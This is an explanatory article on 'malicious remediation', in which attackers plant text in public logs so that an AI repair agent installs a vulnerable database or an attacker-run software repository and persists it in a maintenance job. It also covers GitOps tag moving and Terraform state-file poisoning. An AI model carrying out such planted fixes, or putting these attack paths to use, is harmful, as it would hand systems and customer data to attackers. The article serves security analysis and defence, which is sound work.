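# Malicious remediation: how an AI repair agent can be led to make a system exploitable

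## How a repair agent decides what to fix

Malicious remediation is a change that an AI repair agent makes or recommends as a fix, but that an adversary has chosen because it weakens the system. The agent acts with access that its owner deliberately gave it. The adversary attacks by influencing the agent's diagnosis or its choice of fix.

A repair agent, or remediation agent, is an AI system that diagnoses a fault, vulnerability or deviation and proposes or carries out a change meant to correct it. Repair agents belong to a wider field called AIOps, the use of AI to run IT operations, including fault detection, diagnosis and repair. The research firm Gartner introduced the term AIOps in 2016, according to a survey by Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025). The goal is older than the term, and *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) connects it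 with Kephart and Chess's idea of autonomic computing, in which systems configure, repair and protect themselves. Large language models added the ability to read the material human engineers use, such as error logs, trouble tickets, manuals and source code, and to write commands in response.

### One honest repair

Take a fictional web shop that sells tea. Its owner has written down in three lines how the servers should be:

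```
admin port:         closed to the internet
connections:        encrypted
database version:   8.0 or later
```

Staff manage the servers through the admin port. Encryption keeps eavesdroppers from reading card numbers, and the version rule rules out earlier releases of the database, which have security holes that attackers know about. Together, the lines form the shop's desired state, a description of how the system should be. An agent judges the system against this description. Drift is a difference between the running system and its desired state.

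One night a maintenance job rebuilds the shop's database server from an old disk image that contains version 7.4. By morning some customers cannot pay.

*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, August 2025) describes three ways to start the agent: an automatic alert, a ticket or chat message from a user, and a fixed schedule. At the tea shop, an alert goes off when failed payments pass a threshold. The agent then *observes*. It collects telemetry (the logs, metrics and request traces that a system records about its own operation). Failed payments began to climb shortly after two in the morning, and the log contains errors about a function that the database does not recognise. The agent also queries the servers directly and finds that the admin port is closed, connections are encrypted and the database is at version 7.4.

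Next it *compares* these readings with the three lines, and only the version line fails. This is drift, but it does not yet explain the payments, so the agent goes on to *diagnose* the cause, which engineers call root cause analysis. The job history contains the night's rebuild, and the database's release notes list the missing function as new in 8.0, so one cause accounts for both problems.

The agent now has to *choose* among several changes that would stop the alert. It could rewrite the payment code to work without the missing function, which would satisfy the customers but leave a vulnerable database in place. Only an upgrade restores the third line. The shop's runbook, a written procedure for routine repairs, lists the steps: make a backup, install version 8.0 from the database maker's software repository, and restart. The agent also decides to point the maintenance job at a current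 image so that the fault doesn't return the next night. It *applies* both changes, then *checks* the result by reading the version again, testing the other two lines and confirming that failed payments drop to their usual level.

A reconciliation loop repeatedly observes a system, compares it with the desired state and changes it to match. Commercial products have the same parts. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says its DevOps Agent's repair plans contain actions to resolve the incident, validate success and revert the change if necessary.

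### The loop in notation

Write *O* for the observed state, *D* for the desired state as the agent believes it to be, and *K* for what the agent knows about fixes. The action *a* is then

*a* = π(*D*, *O*, *K*)

where π is whatever procedure turns the three inputs into a choice. "Believes" carries no claim about the inner life of a program: *D* is simply the description of correctness on which the agent's output depends. After acting, the agent takes a new observation *O*′ and closes the case if *O*′ agrees with *D*.

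*D* therefore determines what counts as a fault, helps to select the fix, and sets the standard for the final check. Suppose somebody has led the tea shop's agent to believe that the database must stay at 7.4 because newer versions break payments. When the agent checks a healthy server at 8.0, it finds drift, installs the vulnerable release, reads back "7.4" and records a success, all without any step of the loop malfunctioning.

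An error in *K* can do harm even when *D* is correct. Suppose the runbook names a software repository that an attacker controls. The agent installs version 8.0 from there, and the check passes with the attacker's code on the server, because all three lines of *D* hold and none of them restricts where software comes from. A check against *D* can catch a bad fix only where *D* covers what the fix damages, and a three-line file covers very little. Forged readings in *O* can also do harm by causing the agent to repair a fault that does not exist.

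### Declared and inferred desired states

How exposed the three inputs are depends on the kind of program that runs the loop. The simpler kind is a fixed-rule controller, which applies a written file literally. *Accelerating Control Systems with GitOps* (Gonzalez and Acosta, 2025) describes one at Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory. Fermilab is moving parts of its accelerator control software to Kubernetes, a system for deploying and managing applications. The engineers keep their configurations in Git, which records every version of a file. Anyone who wants a change proposes it there, and colleagues review it. A program called Flux continuously watches the files and makes the running system match them.

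A file like this is a declared desired state, meaning a desired state written down in an authoritative record. The controller's *D* is the exact text of the file. *K* hardly matters, because the controller only sets each listed item to its listed value.

At the tea shop, a fixed-rule controller would have detected version 7.4 and restored 8.0 without reading the logs. It would have done the same every morning, because nothing in the file covers the maintenance job. If the payments had failed for a reason that the file's three lines don't cover, it would have done nothing. If someone had gotten a file through review that set the admin port to open, the controller would have opened the port.

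A language-model agent can use more information than a script. Microsoft makes this contrast when promoting its Azure SRE Agent, which repairs systems in the company's cloud. According to the company's documentation, scripts run the same action whatever the context, whereas the agent considers its findings from the investigation, its memory of past incidents and the recommendations in its knowledge base. It might respond to the same symptom with a restart in one case and extra capacity in another. The choice depends on what "healthy" means for that system at that time. Often nobody has written that down, so the agent works from an inferred desired state, which it derives from logs, tickets, runbooks, memory or training.

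An agent infers what to fix from information that many people supply. A survey by Zhang and colleagues found that research systems built on language models had begun to draw on documentation, source code, question-and-answer collections and incident reports, in addition to telemetry. Users of the software often write the incident reports. According to the survey, earlier systems started root cause analysis from automated fault detection, while newer ones increasingly start from reports that people submit. Commercial products also use records of past investigations. AWS's DevOps Agent gained a store of "reflections" in September 2026, according to its change log, *What's new*. When an operator corrects a past investigation, the agent records a lesson for future investigations of the same alarm. An agent's criteria for a healthy system and its choice of repair can therefore change without anyone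 editing a configuration file.

The tea shop's agent found the faulty maintenance job because it could draw inferences from the job history and the release notes, which the literal controller could not read. A stricter design that removed inference would lose this ability. But the same ability also exposes the loop to attack. In a fixed-rule controller, telemetry can only fill *O*, and no log entry can rewrite the file. A language model receives the log entry, the runbook and the description of the desired state as text, and nothing in that text ensures that the model uses the log entry only as evidence about *O*. A sentence in a log that names a cause and recommends a fix can therefore end up in *K* or *D*, and Pasquini and colleagues' telemetry attack exploits this.

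Many deployments will mix specified and inferred desired state. An agent may have a reviewed file that sets ports and versions but infer everything else, including which deviations matter.

### How much the agent does alone

Zhang and colleagues sort assisted repair into five levels of automation. The examples from the tea shop are added here for illustration.

| Level | What the model contributes | At the tea shop |
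|---|---|---|
| Assisted questioning | Answers to an operator's questions | Which release introduced the missing function |
| Mitigation solution generation | A suggested remedy in words | Advice to upgrade the database |
| Command recommendation | An existing command or script for the operator to use | The owner's stored upgrade script |
| Script generation | A new script for this particular fault | A script that upgrades the database and corrects the maintenance job |
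| Automatic execution | The script and its execution | The upgrade runs before the owner is awake |

A person applies the fix if the agent does no more than generate a script, but an agent with automatic execution applies it itself. Pasquini and colleagues call these modes human-in-the-loop and fully autonomous, and they assume the attacker does not know which mode the target uses. A false remedy therefore has to work in both, so the attacker makes it resemble a common and valid solution.

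Little published research covers the more autonomous systems. Zhang and colleagues found few studies of automatic execution and considered its practical effectiveness unproven. Bilal and colleagues, whose search ran to 28 August 2026, identified 13 operational systems with a direct evaluation. Eight only read and analyse, while the other five can propose or carry out limited changes. None of the 13 evaluations covered the full sequence of proposal, independent verification, execution and rollback. These counts probably understate what is in use, since companies describe some systems only in engineering reports or product documents, as Bilal and colleagues acknowledge, and do not describe others at all.

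According to Microsoft's documentation, the Azure SRE Agent had two main modes as of June 2026. In Review mode, the agent proposes a change to cloud infrastructure and waits for an administrator to approve or deny it. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports afterwards. The agent as a whole defaults to Review, but that setting is only a fallback. Each incident response plan and scheduled task has its own mode, which defaults to Autonomous. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and security alerts, but operators have to select it for each incident plan.

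The company also advises operators to start in Review mode, watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, and switch to Autonomous for the triggers whose proposals they consistently approve. Sensible proposals during that period are decent evidence of how the agent handles ordinary faults, but much weaker evidence of how it will behave when someone feeds it false material.

The mode determines only whether the agent must ask before acting. Separate permissions control what it can access, and these can be broad. Microsoft states that the agent can run any command in Azure's command-line tool, from restarting an application to assigning access roles.

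AWS has been more restrictive. Its DevOps Agent could investigate but not alter customers' resources until 25 August 2026, when AWS introduced "directed actions", operations that an operator explicitly asks the agent to perform. Read-only actions are available by default, but customers must enable those that create or modify resources. The feature's permission set, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), describes its purpose as "operator-approved mutations". Takayama (2026) tested the feature within days and quoted its documentation in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*. An operator must approve every change at the moment of execution, and the agent then receives temporary credentials for that operation alone. The agent can perform only operations on a list that AWS maintains, and it refuses to delete resources even when the operator approves.

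In one of Takayama's two trials, on a demonstration system with a broken network route, the agent found the fault, asked for approval, added the missing route and brought the application back. In the other, the agent correctly planned to restore a firewall rule that let the application reach its database, but that operation was not on the list, so it could not carry out the repair.

AWS has since widened the feature. Its *Document history*, which now calls the product AWS Ops Agent, lists expanded actions in connected services such as GitHub and ServiceNow from 20 November 2026. On 2 December, AWS added guidance on repair plans that an operator runs one stage at a time and can stop or roll back.

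When a fix needs approval, a person reviews it before it is applied, but that person starts from the agent's account of the problem. In Microsoft's sample request, the administrator sees a one-sentence diagnosis, a proposed restart and a warning about brief downtime. The agent wrote all of this from the same *D*, *O* and *K* it used to choose the fix.

### Two uses of the term

Pasquini and colleagues use "malicious remediation" for a repair that the attacker selects in advance. For example, the agent might install a software version with a known flaw that lets the attacker run code on the server. InstaTunnel's *Autonomous IaC Drift*, a vendor blog post from January 2026, uses the term for an agent that mistakes an engineer's emergency patch for drift and reverses it. The post describes a scenario but documents no incident, so it is evidence of little beyond how people use the term.

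Whether a harmful repair is an accident or malicious remediation depends on who chose the change. In InstaTunnel's scenario, the agent restores a setting that the shop's own engineers once wrote down, and the attacker may have done nothing except wait. Under this section's definition, that is an accident that benefits an attacker. It becomes malicious remediation if the attacker arranged it, for instance by provoking the emergency in the expectation that the agent would undo the patch, or by getting the weak setting into the written record beforehand.

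## How this differs from breaking into the system directly

Malicious remediation succeeds only if the adversary can write to some input the agent reads, the resulting fix leaves the system in a state the adversary can exploit, and the agent's own final check still passes. The agent then closes the case with the weakness in place.

In the notation of the repair loop, let *s* be the state of the system before the repair, and let *E* be the set of states that the adversary knows how to exploit, with *s* outside *E*. A hat marks an input that the adversary may have corrupted. The attack succeeds if

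*a* = π(*D̂*, *Ô*, *K̂*), *a*(*s*) ∈ *E*, and the new observation *O*′ agrees with *D̂*.

One corrupted input can be enough, even if the other two are accurate. The condition on the final check matters because an agent that detects that its repair failed may revert it or call a person, leaving the adversary little time to use the weakness.

Experiments so far cover only part of this condition. Pasquini and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent's remedy matched the one the attacker intended. They did not score the agent's final check or go on to break into the weakened systems.

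### Two attacks on the tea shop

Suppose the tea shop is healthy and meets all three lines of its desired state. Two attackers want the customer records.

One attacker breaks in by tricking an engineer into typing a password on a fake login page. The attacker uses the password to enter the company's private network, reaches the admin port from there and installs a hidden program on the database server.

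The other attacker only visits the website. When a visitor asks for a product that doesn't exist, the site logs an error that includes what the visitor typed. The attacker sends hundreds of these requests, using the typed text to claim that a faulty build of the database is causing the errors and that a corrected build is available from a software repository, which the attacker runs. The errors set off an alert, which starts the agent. The agent reads the log, accepts the explanation, and installs "version 8.0" from the attacker's repository. It also adds that repository to the nightly maintenance job to keep the fault from coming back.

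The agent then checks its work and finds that all three lines of the desired state hold. The errors have also stopped, because the attacker has stopped sending requests. An attacker who causes the symptom can also end it, so a falling error rate is poor evidence that the repair worked.

| | Direct breach | Malicious remediation |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A staff password and a route to the admin port | The public website |
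| Credentials behind the change | The engineer's, stolen | The agent's own |
| Record of the change | A login and commands that no ticket explains | An alert, a diagnosis and a repair |
| After an engineer removes the bad software | The attacker has to get back in | The maintenance job reinstalls it overnight |
| Other servers | The attacker has to reach each one | The agent can repeat the repair on each one |
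| Step still needed | None, since the attacker has control | None here, but often an exploit |

The website attacker described by Pasquini and colleagues needs only a target with a public interface and at least one log, metric or trace that records something a visitor supplied. The attacker cannot edit old entries or change how the system keeps its logs, and can cause new entries only by doing things the site permits.

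The website attacker gives up the control that an intruder has by typing commands and seeing the results. The attack depends on the agent reading the right entry and choosing the planted fix, and the attacker receives no report of whether it did. Some of Pasquini and colleagues' attacks failed because the planted text never reached the agent, and others because the agent ignored the text or identified it as malicious.

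The audit log correctly records the agent as the author of the change, and the agent had permission to make it. Traces of the attack are in the web server's log, next to the attacker's network address, so an investigator has to connect the two records. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, recommends linking every request, model call, tool call and approval in a single trace, which would make that connection easier. The agent's written diagnosis may also mislead the investigator. In one demonstration by Pasquini and colleagues, the agent repeated the planted cause and added the web server's exact version number. The attacker had not supplied this true detail, and it made the false explanation look like the product of an investigation.

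How long the weakness lasts depends on where the false belief is stored. If it stays within one investigation, an engineer can remove the bad software, and it won't return unless another alert leads the agent to the same text. At the tea shop, the false belief entered the maintenance job. It could also enter the written desired state or the agent's memory, and the agent would then treat the engineer's correction as drift and reverse it. An intruder who breaks in directly can also leave hidden programs that survive a clean-up, but here the owner's own repair process restores the weakness.

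A repair agent already has access to every machine it maintains, so one wrong decision can affect all of them without the attacker moving from machine to machine. This follows from how such agents work, but Pasquini and colleagues attacked one application at a time, so their results do not show how far a bad repair would spread.

The last row of the table varies with the fix, and an agent can make exactly the repair the attacker wanted without it ever leading to a breach. Pasquini and colleagues tested three kinds of fix. Adding a malicious software repository lets the attacker's code onto the server during installation, so the attacker has little left to do. If the agent downgrades a service to a vulnerable version, the attacker still needs a working exploit and a network route to the service, and a database that accepts connections only from the shop's own web server may be out of reach.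 Switching a service's health checks from encrypted to unencrypted connections helps only an attacker who can already intercept the traffic.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on behalf of a person who lacks it. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

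Tymshare offered its customers a compiler that could write debugging output to a file they named. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write to any file there, including the company's billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the billing records.

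Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and the company, with no way to specify which one it was using for a given write. A list of forbidden file names would not have solved this, because the directory held other sensitive files and some customers might have had good reason to write there. Hardy also pointed out that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the engineers added the permission. Similarly, a repair agent that reads visitors' text may do limited harm while it can only diagnose problems, but become dangerous once its owner lets it make changes.

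The tea shop's agent is a deputy in this sense because it has the right to install software on the server, and the text of a visitor who lacks that right directs how the agent uses it. Podala Narasimha's list of threats includes the confused deputy, as an agent that uses its own broad permissions when it should use those of the person making the request. The proposed remedy is to have the agent carry the user's identity as well as its own, so that an action goes through only if both the user and the agent are allowed to take it.

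That remedy works when an employee asks the agent for something the employee isn't allowed to do. It does not work against the website attack, because the visitor never asks the agent for anything. The agent is doing a task for the shop's owner, and the installation would pass a check of the owner's permissions.

Hardy's own solution carries over better. He proposed capabilities, which are tokens that each identify a particular object and authorise the holder to use it. The customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and had none for the billing records. Similarly, the tea shop could give its agent a capability to install software only from the database maker's repository. A log entry could still name another repository, but the agent would be unable to install from it. Capabilities do not prevent harmful choices that fall within the authority the agent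 needs for honest work. If the maker's repository still offers version 7.4, for example, the agent can install it.

### False targets and false readings

Control engineers distinguish the set point, which is the value a system should reach, from the sensor reading, which is the value it appears to have. A simple thermostat acts on the difference between them,

*e* = *r* − *y*

where *r* is the set point and *y* the reading. Suppose that both are 20 degrees, so the heating is off. Someone who turns the dial to 25 makes *e* equal to 5, and the heating comes on. Someone who holds an ice pack against the sensor until it reads 15 also makes *e* equal to 5, with the same result.

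The owner can discover the ice pack by checking a second thermometer across the room, which will show that the room is much warmer than the sensor indicates. To notice the turned dial, someone has to know what temperature the owner wanted, because once the room reaches 25 degrees, every thermometer in it will match the set point.

If the repair loop is compared to a thermostat, the desired state *D* corresponds to the set point and the observed state *O* to the temperature reading. *K*, the agent's knowledge of fixes, has no counterpart because a thermostat has only one remedy.

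A planted log line can corrupt both the reading and the target. In Pasquini and colleagues' experiments, the attacker's text gave a false cause for the errors and a matching fix. At the tea shop, the false cause corrupts the reading by leading the agent to believe the database is faulty. The fix enters *K* as a suggestion, then becomes part of the target when the agent looks for the "corrected" build after the repair and counts its presence as success. Nothing in the shop's three-line file conflicts with this addition, whereas a planted claim that the database should run version 7.4 would at least contradict the version line.

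More measurement would help with only part of this. If the agent ran a test payment, it would find that payments work and that the story about a faulty database is doubtful, but the test could not establish which repository the owner trusts.

Protecting the log against tampering would not stop the attack either, because the entry accurately records what a visitor typed. The mistake is treating the visitor's words as evidence about the database.

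### The difference from ordinary prompt injection

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places text in material an AI system will read to change what the system does. Typically, the text replaces the system's task. For example, a web page that an assistant is summarising might contain an instruction to forget the summary and send the user's files to a stranger.

In malicious remediation, the agent's task is still to find the cause of a fault and fix it, and the agent appears to do so throughout. The attacker supplies a wrong answer to the question the agent is already working on. Pasquini and colleagues call this "adversarial reward-hacking". Reward hacking is the tendency of AI systems to satisfy a badly specified goal through a shortcut, and here the attacker plants the shortcut.

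Malicious remediation overlaps with indirect prompt injection. Under the broad definition, a log line that misleads a repair agent is indirect prompt injection. But malicious remediation does not require a language model, since a fixed-rule controller will also apply a weak setting that an attacker gets into its file. Bilal and colleagues' threat model lists prompt-borne attacks and compromised operational evidence separately, but a planted log line belongs under both.

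The distinction mattered in practice in one experiment. Pasquini and colleagues took ten standard prompt injection phrases from public sources and joined each to a malicious fix. They planted the combined text in the logs of a social network application, where an agent running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had been the easiest target for their tailored text. They also switched off the model's external safeguards. They ran each attack three times, and none succeeded. The agent identified the text as malicious in just over half of the cases and ignored it in most of the others.

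This comparison doesn't show that the tailored text worked because it kept the task intact. That text also gave a believable cause for the errors and lacked the stock phrases that developers train models to resist. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap.

### Earlier attacks assumed someone already inside

Researchers had studied attacks on automated defenders before language models took on repair work. In *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense*, Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021) built a simulator for training network defenders by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions score highest. The simulated attacker already controls some machines on the network. It misleads the defender through its actions on those machines, not by forging log entries. The defender sees only counts of events such as logins,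 file transfers and failed requests.

The attacker has to solve two problems. It first looks for a false observation *ô* that would push the defender's policy, π(*a*|*ô*), towards actions with the highest value of

𝔼[Σ γ^*t* *r̂*_*t*]

where *r̂*_*t* is the attacker's own reward at step *t* and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. It then works out which actions on the machines it controls are most likely to produce *ô*.

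Molina-Markham and colleagues illustrated the danger on a simulated network of ten machines. Against a data thief who used only known techniques, some of their defenders learned to lure the thief into a decoy network. When the thief added actions that resembled the work of ordinary users, a defender with the same settings failed to learn a suitable policy, and the thief took the real data most of the time. This example shows a defender performing badly, whereas malicious remediation is closer to an attacker inducing a specific action. The researchers also wanted to model that kind of attack but left a full study of it to future work.

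In *WIP: Steerability of Autonomous Cyber-Defense Agents by Meta-Attackers*, Burbano analyses an attacker who has partially compromised the defence agent itself, and asks which of the agent's components would give the attacker the greatest advantage. According to Pasquini and colleagues, the version that Burbano and two co-authors published in 2025 lets the attacker create or modify logs and alerts at will.

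An attacker has less need for this kind of foothold when the agent uses a language model. To mislead a defender that reads only event counts, the attacker has to calculate which counts to produce and then produce them. If the agent reads text, the attacker can instead write a sentence naming the action they want, and a visitor to a public website can often get such a sentence into a log.

### Has the attacker already won?

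Molina-Markham and colleagues excluded attackers who edit logs directly, arguing that anyone with that much access would be so powerful that they would not start by attacking the AI. The same reasoning supports a general objection that malicious remediation is not a separate threat, because a person who can change what the agent treats as correct can already compromise the system without the agent.

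One way to test the objection is to ask what the attacker could do with the same access if there were no agent. Someone who can write to the main repository of a company that deploys automatically from it could weaken its servers by changing one line. The objection is strong here, although many people can propose changes to a repository without being able to approve them. Pasquini and colleagues use similar logic about their own defence, which learns the format of an application's logs before the agent goes into service. They note that an attacker who could interfere at that stage would already control the application.

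A public log field is very different. Any visitor to the tea shop's website can cause an error that contains the visitor's text. Without an agent, that text sits in a file until someone deletes it, or at worst misleads an engineer who reads it. Public bug forms are similar, since a bug report changes no code until somebody acts on it. In both cases the site's owner deliberately gave strangers this access because it was nearly harmless on its own, but the agent connects it to the power to change the system.

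Many cases fall in between. A junior employee may be allowed to edit the shop's runbook but not to log in to its servers. By misleading the agent, this employee gains the use of any permissions the agent has and the employee lacks. Podala Narasimha assumes the worst case, in which a successful injection gives the attacker full control over the agent's choice of tools and commands. The assumption is a rule for designing safe systems, and the paper reports no measured attacks. Under that assumption, the employee gains nearly everything if the agent can run any command in a cloud provider's command-line tool, as Microsoft's can. The gain is far smaller if the agent can perform only a fixed list of operations, each after an operator's approval.

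## Corrupting the written desired state

An attacker who wants to change what a fixed-rule controller treats as correct has to alter the controller's file or something the file depends on. Configuration files draw on templates, version labels and stored records that other people may control, which can make the attack easier.

### How a repository becomes the authority

Infrastructure as code means describing servers, networks and permissions in machine-readable files that a program uses to set them up. GitOps extends this by keeping the whole configuration, including security policies, in a Git repository, and automated agents continuously enforce that configuration. *GitOps for Capture the Flag Platforms* (Albrechtsen, Mauro and Worm, 2026) describes a hacking competition run this way. One attraction is that an operator can restore an earlier version of the system by reverting a commit,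 a recorded set of changes.

OpenGitOps, a standards project whose founding members include Amazon, GitHub and Red Hat, lists four principles. The desired state must describe a result, its storage must keep a complete and unalterable history, software agents must pull it automatically, and they must continuously try to apply it. The history requirement makes it hard to falsify old versions but doesn't stop anyone from adding a bad new version, which the agents will then apply.

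Flux, which Fermilab uses, and Argo CD, which the hacking competition used, both do this for Kubernetes. They differ in what they correct by default, according to Flux's *Kustomization* and Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy*.

| Event | Flux | Argo CD |
|---|---|---|
| The repository gets a new commit | Applies it after fetching it | Applies it only if the operator has turned on automated sync, which by default checks every two to three minutes |
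| Someone changes the running system by hand | Reverts the change at the next check, at an interval the operator sets (at least 60 seconds) | Leaves the change alone unless the operator has turned on self-healing, which by default acts after five seconds |
| Someone removes an item from the repository | Deletes it from the system if the operator has chosen pruning | Keeps it unless the operator has turned on pruning |

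Neither controller checks whether the file's contents are sensible. Likewise, HashiCorp's *Terraform Allows Arbitrary File Write During Init Operation* (2023) states that Terraform, the company's infrastructure-as-code tool, treats the configuration as trusted when it plans and applies changes, and does not try to defend against malicious components.

### Changes to the repository and ways around it

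The most direct attack is to get a weak setting merged into the repository. The attacker needs either the credentials of someone who can merge changes or a proposal that a reviewer approves. Argo CD's *Best Practices* recommends keeping configuration in a separate repository from application code, partly so that application developers don't automatically get access to production.

A malicious change to the written desired state can be very small. Pecka, ben Othmane and Valani (2022), in *Making Secure Software Insecure without Changing Its Code*, built a test pipeline from common tools and attacked it in four ways. In one attack, they added a short network object to Kubernetes that opened an internal messaging service to outside connections. This required an account with permission to add such objects. In another, they used a privileged account on the build server to plant a backdoor while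 the server packaged the application.

The build server in that pipeline deployed the software without a GitOps controller, so these attacks did not corrupt a desired state. But if someone merged the same network object into a repository that Flux enforces, Flux would create the opening and recreate it after an engineer deleted it.

An attacker can sometimes change the desired state without a merge. Argo CD lets an operator set parameter overrides on an application, and its *Tracking and Deployment Strategies* states that these take precedence over the repository. Someone with permission to edit the application's settings can therefore change the desired state without editing the manifests, the files that describe it. Pen Test Partners' *Terraform token abuse speculative plan* describes a similar bypass in Terraform Cloud, HashiCorp's hosted service. The testers used an access token to run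 their own configuration against a workspace that was supposed to take its configuration from GitHub.

Automation platforms run "speculative plans" to preview what a configuration would change. *GitFlops* (Ward, 2024) explains how attackers can use malicious plugins or external data sources to gain cloud access during such a plan. The attacker needs to get a configuration previewed but may not need anyone to approve it. These last two attacks run the attacker's code directly, so they are closer to a break-in than to malicious remediation. They matter here because an owner who relies on review before merging may think it covers every way into the loop.

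### Templates and labels that change meaning

Most companies import some of their configuration from shared templates, which Terraform calls modules. Argo CD's guidance gives the example of a configuration that imports its base from the latest version of another project's repository. That configuration's meaning can change from one day to the next even if the company's own files stay the same. An attacker who can write to the shared project can therefore alter the configuration without access to the company's repository, and the company's reviewers have no change to review.

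As a partial safeguard, Terraform records the versions it selects in a lock file so that it can select them again next time. But HashiCorp's *Dependency Lock File* explains that this covers only providers, the plugins Terraform uses to control particular services. For remote modules, Terraform selects the newest version that the configuration allows, so an attacker who can publish a new release of a module may reach every user who hasn't specified an exact version.

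A reviewer who checks Terraform's preview can still miss a destructive command. Averlon's *Terraform Providers*, a vendor blog post, shows a resource that runs one. The preview lists the resource but not the command, and the module might also contain dozens of legitimate resources. The reviewer would have to read the module's source code to find the command.

Terraform's initial download step, init, is meant to let users inspect modules and providers before running anything riskier. The vulnerability that HashiCorp disclosed in 2023 let a specially written configuration make Terraform write arbitrary files during this step. HashiCorp judged that the flaw added little risk for many deployments, but it affected a step that cautious reviewers depend on.

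Attackers can also exploit version labels. A Git tag such as "v1.2.0" points to a commit, and anyone with permission can point it at a different one. Argo CD's documentation describes moving the tag as the normal way to redeploy an application that follows it. The controller detects the change at its next comparison and, if automated sync is on, applies it. If the configuration specifies a range such as "1.2.*", an attacker can add a newer tag within that range without changing existing ones.

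Permission to create or move tags can be easier to get than permission to merge, because review rules for the main branch may not cover tags. According to Argo CD's documentation, when a branch and a tag share a name, Argo CD may select either. Although the documentation describes this as a reliability problem, it could also help an attacker who can create branches but not move tags.

Red Hat's *OpenShift GitOps recommended practices* (2025) advises operators to deploy versioned manifests, never the latest state of a repository. This gives them control over when a change reaches each system, though someone can still move a version tag to a different commit. A commit hash, a fingerprint computed from the commit's contents, always refers to the same files. But pinning a system to a hash means security fixes no longer arrive automatically, so someone has to update each hash or the system will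 stay on a version with known vulnerabilities. A hash also doesn't show who wrote the files; that evidence has to come from signed commits or attestations.

### State files

Terraform keeps a state file that records the resources it manages and their settings. It compares this record with the configuration and the cloud to work out what to change.

*Hacking Terraform State for Privilege Escalation* (Grzelak, 2024), an article published by the company Plerion, considers an attacker who can edit only the storage bucket that holds this file. Without changing the configuration, the attacker can, for example, add an entry to the file for an existing server that is not in the configuration. On its next run, Terraform treats the server as one that the owner has removed from the configuration, and plans to delete it.

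In the repair loop's notation, the attacker has corrupted *O*, the record of what exists, and left *D* alone. Deleting an ordinary server mostly causes an outage, but deleting a firewall or a log collector could leave the system exploitable. According to the security company BoostSecurity, an altered state file can also make Terraform load an attacker's provider, whose code runs during both the preview and the change itself. A person who previews a change before approving it would already have run the attacker's code.

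An attacker may need only write access to the directory where Terraform runs. *Wiz CTF #7* (Mundrathi, 2026) describes solving a security challenge in which a scheduled job ran Terraform in a directory that the contestant could write to. The contestant placed a poisoned state file there first and waited for the job to use it. Terraform checked the format of the surrounding metadata, so the false record had to be consistent.

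These are demonstrations, but real intruders have also targeted state files. Pellitteri, in *SCARLETEEL Operation Leveraging Terraform, Kubernetes, and AWS for Data Theft*, describes an intrusion that began in a compromised container and ended in the theft of proprietary software and credentials. The intruders tried to use a Terraform state file to reach the victim's other AWS accounts, but Pellitteri does not describe them altering it.

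### Security baselines

A security baseline is a set of minimum settings that an organisation judges its systems against. Fermilab's modernisation project, for example, follows hardening guidelines from CISA and NIST, two US government agencies, according to Gonzalez and Acosta. An attacker who can edit the baseline can lower the standard, while one who can alter only the running system may get the owner to lower it.

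AWS's *Using drift-aware change sets* describes two ways to resolve drift in CloudFormation, its infrastructure-as-code service: overwrite the running system with the written settings, or update the written settings to match the running system. After the second, CloudFormation stops reporting drift, though the resource hasn't changed. This is the right outcome when an engineer made a good change and forgot to write it down. If an attacker made the change, the same step records the weakness as the intended setting. The attacker needs permission to alter the system once, and someone must then accept the change as intended. AWS's documentation reports no abuse of drift-aware change sets.

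An attacker might also remove a setting from the baseline's protection. Flux's *Selective drift correction with ignore rules* (2026) describes rules, added in August 2026, that make Flux ignore chosen fields. Without such a rule, if a repository specifies two copies of a program and an autoscaler raises the number to five under heavy load, Flux and the autoscaler undo each other's changes indefinitely. An ignore rule lets the autoscaler control that number while Flux corrects everything else.

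When Flux is the only program managing an ignored field, it keeps whatever value it finds, including one set by hand. A person who could add an ignore rule for a security setting could weaken that setting without Flux restoring it. A rule that names no target applies to every resource in the group, so a careless rule could also stop Flux from restoring a weakened security setting.

### When the record is out of date

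A written record can also cause harm when nobody has tampered with it. Suppose the tea shop runs on Kubernetes, and Flux checks it against a repository every ten minutes. The repository specifies an open port through which suppliers send stock updates. The program behind the port has a flaw, and an attacker finds it.

| Time | Port in the repository | Port in the running system | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
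| 21:40 | Open | Open | The attacker starts copying customer records |
| 21:52 | Open | Closed | An engineer closes the port by hand, and the copying stops |
| 22:00 | Open | Open | Flux detects drift and reopens the port |
| 22:01 | Open | Open | The attacker's program, still retrying, reconnects |
| 22:15 | Closed | Open | A colleague approves the engineer's change to the file |
| 22:17 | Closed | Closed | Flux fetches the new version and closes the port |

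This sequence can happen without an AI or an altered file. *O* was correct, and *D* accurately recorded a decision that had made sense that afternoon. The attacker only had to keep trying, and the customers would lose their data even if the attacker had not planned the reversal.

The settings determine how long a manual fix lasts. If a loop checks every *T* minutes and an engineer makes a change at a random moment, the change lasts *T*/2 minutes on average, or five minutes at the tea shop. With Argo CD's self-healing on, it would last about five seconds by default, which may be too short for the engineer to see that it worked. With self-healing off, it lasts until something else triggers a sync. According to Argo CD, if an application has several sources, a change in one can trigger a sync even when the others haven't changed.

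CloudFormation applies changes when someone deploys, so it may reverse an emergency fix long after the emergency. When it launched the drift-aware feature, AWS (2025) cited incident troubleshooting as a reason for it. In an example from AWS's *Safely Handle Configuration Drift with CloudFormation Drift-Aware Change Sets*, an engineer raises a program's memory from 128 to 512 megabytes during an outage. Later, a developer unaware of the change sets the written value to 256. An ordinary preview compares the new file with the old one and shows an increase from 128 to 256. The drift-aware preview also reads the live value and shows that the deployment would cut memory from 512 to 256, which could bring the outage back.

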